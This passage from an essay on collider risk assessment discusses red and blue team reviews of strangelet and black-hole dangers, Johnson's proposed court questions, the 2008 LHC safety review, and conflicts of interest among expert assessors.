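The experts agreed that the collider was safe, so Calogero wasn't seriously worried about it, but he was troubled by how they had reached and presented that conclusion. Many of the physicists he spoke to seemed more concerned with public relations than with objectivity. Some of them disliked outside scrutiny of their own experiments but insisted on it for biologists who altered genes.

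He proposed giving the job to two teams. A blue team would assess the danger as objectively as it could, while a red team would try to prove, with sound scientific arguments, that the experiment was dangerous. The blue team could then object that the red team's assumptions were too far-fetched. He thought everyone who had assessed the Brookhaven collider had worked as a blue team.

Kent's paper of 2000 is some evidence that the method works. He wrote it explicitly as a devil's advocate and found gaps that two groups of well-qualified physicists had missed or played down. He also found a danger that neither group had seriously considered. A positive strangelet is harmless on Earth, but inside the Sun the pressure would overcome its repulsion. He therefore advised care with old detector parts that someone might reuse in a spacecraft, a remote possibility that takes almost no effort to guard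 against.

But two teams can't decide how much risk to accept, and a red team can nearly always find something. This is why Kent wanted people to agree on a limit before anyone did the calculations. Calogero's asteroid-based benchmark of one in a trillion a year could serve as that limit, but Kent found comparisons with natural risks unpersuasive. Everyone alive will die within about 120 years, he wrote, but that doesn't excuse an industry that kills 10,000 people a year who never agreed to the risk. He also noted that people may be able to deflect asteroids. These are good objections to basing the limit on asteroid risk, but they don't show that the benchmark is too lax. It allows six expected deaths per thousand years, which would satisfy Kent's own test about bystanders.

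Both men wanted the assessment to come much earlier. Calogero argued for doing it before so much money has been spent that cancelling the experiment would be too wasteful. Brookhaven's director asked for a review when the machine was nearly ready. Calogero also said he would be puzzled if physicists were spending less than a few percent of the experiment's cost on studying the risk. For a $500 million collider, 2% would be $10 million, enough to pay for several years of work by both teams. Kent thought that more theoretical research, and perhaps some cautious preliminary experiments, could almost certainly have lowered the bounds a great deal.

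### Questions for a court

Johnson wanted judges to be able to decide such disputes, though a judge can't check the physics. He suggested examining the people and the process behind a safety argument instead. A court could ask:

- **Theory:** How new is the theory behind the argument, and how often have physicists changed their minds about it?
- **Work:** How many untested assumptions does the argument need, and how likely are mistakes in the data or the calculations?
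- **Pressure:** Could a physicist express doubts without damaging his or her career?
- **Interests:** Who chose and employs the assessors, and what would they lose if the experiment stopped?

Witnesses would have to answer under oath, and the court could demand internal documents.

Johnson applied these questions to the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's much larger machine, and the fear that it would create a black hole. In 1999 physicists said that no foreseeable accelerator could make one. Two years later, theorists showed that this collider might, if space has extra dimensions. CERN's experts then argued that such black holes would evaporate, but in 2004 a respected specialist questioned the theory of evaporation. By 2008 CERN's experts had added an argument that did not rely on evaporation. If such black holes were dangerous, those created by cosmic rays inside white dwarfs, which are very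 dense stars, would have destroyed the stars long ago. Johnson noted that this argument depended on eight observed stars, five of them from a single paper.

He saw the sequence as confident assurances that physicists later abandoned. His criticism of their confidence is fair. But assessors who suspect that an argument might fail should look for another that would still hold, so it would be unreasonable to count the white dwarf argument against them.

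Johnson also described the pressures on physicists. In 1993 Congress canceled a giant collider in Texas after spending $2 billion, and many people lost their jobs. A physicist who warned of disaster and stopped the next machine could never be proved right, and colleagues would blame him or her for the loss. Defenders of colliders reply that physicists have children too and wouldn't risk destroying the Earth. Johnson answers that the question is whether physicists would accept a higher risk than other people would, since nobody suspects them of wanting a disaster. The remark about a comfortable margin suggests that some might.

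These questions can help a judge decide how far to trust an assurance, but not how likely the disaster is. Finding that an assurance came from biased experts is a reason to stop relying on it, but it isn't evidence of danger, just as the failure of a bound isn't. If courts stopped every experiment whose assessors had a stake in it, they would stop most large experiments in physics. Courts would do better to use Johnson's questions to decide when to order a new assessment by other people.

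No court had examined the merits by the time he wrote. In 2008, a federal court in Hawaii dismissed a lawsuit against the Large Hadron Collider for lack of jurisdiction, and CERN has legal immunity in the countries where it operates.

### The 2008 review

The Large Hadron Collider also collides heavy nuclei, at about 30 times Brookhaven's energy. Cosmic rays with that much energy are rare. Dar and colleagues calculated that this would make the limit from supernovae about 50,000 times weaker, or roughly 1 in 10,000 a year, and they advised finding better arguments.

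CERN's management commissioned a review shortly before the LHC started. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) used several years of measurements from Brookhaven that nobody had in 1999. The particles produced there matched a simple model of a furnace at about 1.6 trillion degrees. A strangelet would melt at a tiny fraction of that temperature, so Ellis and colleagues compared making one to producing an ice cube in a furnace. They expected collisions at the LHC to be at least as hot, with nuclear matter spread more thinly, which would make strangelets even less likely.

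The measurements also helped repair the argument from the Moon. Brookhaven had collided copper nuclei, which are similar in size to iron nuclei, and the same model described the results for copper and gold. This made it harder to believe that only gold could produce strangelets. The particles' speeds also supported the assumptions Jaffe and colleagues had made. Ellis and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had rigorously proved that a stable strangelet must have a positive charge, but their main argument no longer depended on that claim.

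So the case for safety became considerably stronger, although much of the new evidence came from running the machine people had feared. The way safety was judged hardly changed. The five authors, four of whom worked at CERN, found no basis for concern, but they did not compare the risk with a limit agreed beforehand. Johnson remarked that a drug company would cause a scandal if it relied on such a panel to approve its own product. His comparison is fair about the choice of assessors, but it doesn't weaken the copper measurements, which anyone with the training could check.

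Ellis and colleagues also noted that cosmic rays had already carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 Large Hadron Collider programs on the Earth, and that the planet still exists. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. The survival of distant stars is better evidence, since people could have seen them explode.

### Brookhaven again, and experts with a stake

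In 2014 Johnson and another law professor, Michael Baram, called for a new review of the Brookhaven collider. Zyga (2014) reported their reasons in *What are the chances that a particle collider's strangelets will destroy the Earth?* The machine was about to run at 18 times the collision rate its designers had planned, and for three weeks it would run at 7.3 units of energy instead of the original 100. According to the 1999 report, collisions at considerably lower energies were the most dangerous kind. Johnson and Baram wanted a new federal commission on the national laboratories to examine the risk, though Johnson said he couldn't tell whether it was high enough to justify closing the collider.

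They had a point, because slow strangelets from low-energy collisions were a partly new possibility. Earlier accelerators had produced vast numbers of low-energy collisions, but they did so by firing a beam at a fixed target, so any strangelets would have flown off at high speed and probably broken up.

A rough calculation would have answered some of their concern. Making 18 times as many collisions raises the yearly limit from supernovae 18-fold. But low-energy cosmic rays are much more common, and the limit in Dar and colleagues' formula varies with the energy to the power of 3.2, so it is more than 4,000 times stricter at 7.3 than at 100. The low-energy run was therefore better covered than the original experiment, as long as strangelets live long enough to reach a star. An independent panel could have published a calculation like this in a few weeks. That would have been worth doing even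 if every physicist at Brookhaven already knew the answer.

Finding independent people is harder because, as Calogero admitted, the best-informed experts are often those who most want to see the results. Critics complained that every member of the 1999 committee either planned to take part in the Brookhaven experiments or had a deep interest in the data. Choosing experts from a rival laboratory doesn't solve the problem. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) points out that CERN could have benefited from a delay at Brookhaven, which makes the reassurance from Dar and colleagues more credible. But CERN was planning its own heavy-ion collisions, and a scare about strangelets would have threatened those too.

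Independence can also be fragile. Calogero described a French committee on major risks that had the power to choose its own subjects and publish its findings. It looked into the danger of running a high-speed railway past a nuclear power station, and soon afterward the government abolished the committee with one line in a budget bill.

Dividing the work helps. Physicists with a stake in the experiment can explain it and make the case for safety, since nobody else knows it as well. Physicists from neighboring fields can look for flaws in that case and be paid and credited for any they find. Neither group has special authority over how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on how people value lives and knowledge. A public body, preferably an international one, should set the limit. As Calogero observed, American institutions had the final say over Brookhaven, although any danger would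 have extended to everyone on Earth.

The critics were not entirely detached either. Kent had financial support from CERN while he wrote his criticism of its physicists, though it doesn't seem to have softened his conclusions. His published article also mistakenly gave the highest of the Brookhaven physicists' limits as twice its actual value. Johnson, a lawyer with no stake in either collider, repeated the error in 2009 when he wrote that they had been comfortable with a risk of 1 in 5,000. Kent corrected the figure to about 1 in 10,000 in 2015, after Johnson asked him about it.
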